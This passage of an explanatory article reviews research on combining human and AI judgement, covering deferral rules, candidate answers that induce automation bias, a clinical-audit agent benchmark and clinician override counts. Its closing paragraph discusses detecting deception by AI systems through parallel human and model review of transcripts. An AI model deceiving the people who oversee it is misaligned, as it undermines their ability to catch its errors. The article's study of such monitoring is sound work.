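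The researchers also tested something like a case list. They took patterns that Xu and colleagues had found, such as people being good at web searches and at spotting manipulation, and wrote them as instructions for a language model, which read each question and chose who should answer it. These rules of thumb had fitted one collection of questions but didn't carry over to this one. Averaged over the eight datasets, the result was about one point below the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance. It was 4.6 points better on one set of deception questions and 6.9 points worse on questions about cultural knowledge.

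A form of learned deferral did no better overall. The researchers trained a probe on 794 questions to predict, from a small Qwen model's activations, whether people would do better than the model. On four of the eight datasets, the combined system scored exactly the same as the humans alone, presumably because the probe sent them every question. On one of those four, the model alone would have been more accurate. The probe had apparently learned which types of question people were good at, but little about individual questions within a type.

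The table shows these results alongside the earlier ones. Shi and colleagues' figures are for Sonnet, except the last, which is an average over all combinations.

| Study | Task | Humans alone | Machine alone | Cap on the gain | Gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fügener and colleagues | Sorting photographs | 71.7% | 77.0% | 12.9 points | 10.0 points |
| Jain and colleagues | Checking facts | 80.6% | 87.7% | Up to 12.3 points | 1.6 points |
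| Xu and colleagues | Mixed questions | 49.9% | 68.9% | 8.9 points | 0.4 points |
| Shi and colleagues | AI safety questions | 62.5% | 65.3% | 12.7 points | −0.3 points |

The caps on the possible gains differ much less than the gains achieved. In the photograph study, the machine's confidence matched its accuracy well, and people could recognise many of the objects it had trouble identifying. The language models' confidence was a much weaker guide to their accuracy, so most of the possible gain was not achieved.

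### Who the humans were

Both language-model studies used lay raters from the online platform Prolific. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the raters correctly answered 12.5% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic problems, and 44.3% of the graduate-level science questions. Specialists would have done better on their own subjects, which might have raised the cap considerably, but they would also have cost more. So the results are better evidence about crowds of paid raters than about doctors, lawyers or a company's trained reviewers.

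A "human" answer in these studies also usually came from three people. In the study by Xu and colleagues, single raters scored 43.5% and the majority scored 49.9%. A system that sends each deferred case to one lay reviewer would probably score closer to the lower figure, while using three reviewers means paying for three reviews per case.

The number of people voting on each question can reverse a comparison. On one dataset, Shi and colleagues had about seven answers per question from people working without AI and only three from people working with it. The larger group was more accurate because more people voted, which made AI assistance look harmful. The researchers removed the older answers before the final analysis.

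### Candidate answers that hide the errors

If people are less accurate than the machine, one remedy is to help them. Shi and colleagues gave raters up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. They put the answers in random order and hid the model's confidence to discourage raters from just taking the first.

Overall human accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. But it fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions Sonnet got wrong, and rose by 7.3 points on those Sonnet got right. As a result, h falls from 12.7% to about 7.1%, which cuts the most that a perfect rule could gain by almost half. When the model's top answer was wrong and another candidate was right, only 11% of the people who chose a listed answer picked the right one on one set of deception questions, and 16% did on questions about which of two replies people preferred.

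A second method split each question into parts and asked people to fill in those the model was unsure of. The model had already filled in most of the parts, so people were mainly checking its work. The method raised overall human accuracy to 64.5%, but accuracy on the questions that the model (Gemini) got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. A company that measured only its reviewers' average accuracy would have counted this as a success. When detailed plans by AI agents were unsafe, people spotted the danger 89.7% of the time without help, 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with the second method.

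The researchers collected each condition in a separate study and can't show that they assigned people at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the fall. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because the fall was large and occurred with both methods. It also resembles the automation bias found in other experiments. In the fact-checking study, Jain and colleagues found that people relied on the AI more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence without its verdict. That seems the more promising design for deferred cases, but it needs testing on cases where the model is confidently wrong.

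### Two agents with nearly the same accuracy

Many organisations would accept a system that is less accurate than their staff if it did most of the work and met a fixed standard. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much human review an AI agent needs to reach such a standard. They tested 16 agents on 750 audits of patient records. In one type of audit, the agent must determine whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It searches the record, applies the clinical definition, gives a verdict and states its confidence.

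The system defers every audit below a confidence cutoff. If it keeps a share c of the audits and gets a share a of those right, and reviewers are right on 90% of the rest, then:

reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × 0.9

The researchers chose each agent's cutoff using half of the audits, aiming five points above the target to allow for chance. They then tested the cutoff, unchanged, on the other half. An agent qualified only if a cautious statistical estimate of the whole system's reliability was still above the target.

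Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of the audits and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of its audits and Sonnet 5 of 29.6%. Over 10,000 audits, GPT-5.4 would need 960 more reviews than Sonnet 5, despite its slightly higher score. If audits were deferred at random, either agent would need human review of just under half of them to reach the 81% that the researchers aimed for. Using Sonnet 5's confidence to choose which audits to defer therefore saved about twice as many reviews as using GPT-5.4's.

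The result is good evidence that accuracy alone is a poor basis for choosing an agent. It is weaker evidence about the systems as a whole, because Chatrath and colleagues assumed the reviewers' 90% accuracy and didn't measure it. Audits on which an agent is unsure may well be harder for clinicians too. Each ten-point drop in the reviewers' accuracy would lower the reliability of the system with GPT-5.4 by about four points and that of the system with Sonnet 5 by about three. The assumption also makes the clinicians the better single source, and no cutoff can raise a system's reliability above their 90%. The combined system saves labour but makes more errors than clinicians alone would, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious an error in an audit is.

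### When people combine the answers themselves

The largest body of evidence comes from experiments in which a person sees the AI's answer and then decides. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 such experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, a person and an AI together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. People with AI did better than people without it, but usually not as well as the AI alone.

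Within this average, people and AI together tended to outperform either alone when the people were better than the AI, but tended to fall short of the AI when the AI was better. In one of the studies, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, while together they reached 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% and the AI 73%, but together they scored only 69%.

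These results don't establish how well deferral works, because more than 95% of the systems were advice systems, in which the human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The losses show that people often choose badly between their own answer and the AI's. A deferral rule takes that choice away from them, which could improve or worsen the results.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out exactly what is required to choose successfully between a human's answer and a machine's. If the question is yes-or-no and the team keeps every answer on which the human and the machine agree, the team's answer differs from the machine's only when the team follows the human against the machine. The team therefore beats the machine if and only if the human is right in more than half of those cases. Likewise, it beats the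 human if and only if the machine is right in more than half of the cases in which the team follows the machine against the human.

The paper is about advice, but its argument also applies to deferral. A deferral system is more accurate than the machine alone exactly when, among the deferred cases, those that only the human gets right outnumber those that only the machine gets right. It is more accurate than the human alone exactly when the reverse is true among the cases the machine keeps. These conditions do little more than define what to count, and a designer still has to find a signal that selects cases for deferral in a way that meets them.

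The researchers counted these cases in seven studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an answer from a real or simulated AI, and then made a final decision. In the table, "overruled" means the clinician kept an answer that the AI disagreed with.

| Study | Clinician alone | AI alone | Final decision | Rightly overruled AI | Wrongly overruled AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
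| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |
| Spine X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |

Clinicians and AI together did better than either alone in all three studies where clinicians alone outperformed the AI, but in none of the four where the AI alone outperformed clinicians. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same division.

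Clinicians in the four unsuccessful studies seem to have trusted the AI too little, judging by Campagner and colleagues' counts. Those who started with a wrong answer kept it 66% of the time when the AI was right. Those who started with the right answer gave it up for the AI's wrong one only 14% of the time. In the three successful studies, clinicians changed their minds more readily in both directions. Campagner and colleagues explain the failures differently, as a "dominance trap" in which a strong machine discourages people from correcting it.

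Another, simpler reason for the pattern is that a better machine will be right more often when a person disagrees with it, so the same degree of stubbornness does more harm.

### Better combinations or full automation

Shi and colleagues conclude that complementarity should be an explicit engineering goal, measured by the gain over the better single source. The caps support this conclusion, because in the two language-model studies people were right where the model was wrong on 9% and 13% of all questions, and most of that knowledge went unused. People's errors also overlapped with a model's errors less than another model's did. If the obstacle is the lack of a good signal, a better one could bring large gains without improving the people or the model.

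One argument for automation is that the cap on what handing decisions to people can gain shrinks as the machine's error rate falls. If a model is right 95% of the time and people can correct 37% of its errors, as the unassisted raters did with Sonnet, a perfect handoff rule adds less than two percentage points of accuracy. Real rules capture only part of that gain and need many reviews to get it.

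Shi and colleagues' choice of questions also supports this view. They considered more than forty collections and kept eight, most often rejecting a collection because a model already scored too high on it. For example, the screening model scored 95.8% on one test of finding hidden flaws in computer code. Combining people and machines looks most promising on the questions that remain after such a selection, and the number of such questions is shrinking.

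The evidence favours automating tasks that have clear answers and on which a machine has a wide, well-measured lead. Sending the machine's uncertain cases to generalists or lay raters would probably add errors and would certainly cost more. Random audits would still be necessary, because the machine's lead may not hold as the mix of cases changes from year to year.

An AI's lead over people depends on the type of case. GPT-5-mini was 32 points ahead of people on one set of reasoning problems and slightly behind them on one set of deceptive conversations. A company that automated everything because the AI was better on average would lose human judgement where it still helped. It is more sensible to decide separately for each type of case, based on how often people correct the AI's mistakes minus how often they change its right answers to wrong ones.

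Detecting deception by AI systems is the hardest case both for full automation and for passing selected cases to people. People and models are about equally good at some of these tasks and make different mistakes, so full automation wastes useful human judgement. But the tested models' confidence did not indicate when to ask a person. Another approach, borrowed from breast screening, is to have a person and a model both examine every case and to investigate whenever either raises a concern. If each misses 30% of deceptive transcripts, with 15% missed by both, together they would catch 85%. They would also raise more false alarms, and someone would have to read every transcript, so this is worthwhile only where a missed case would do serious harm.
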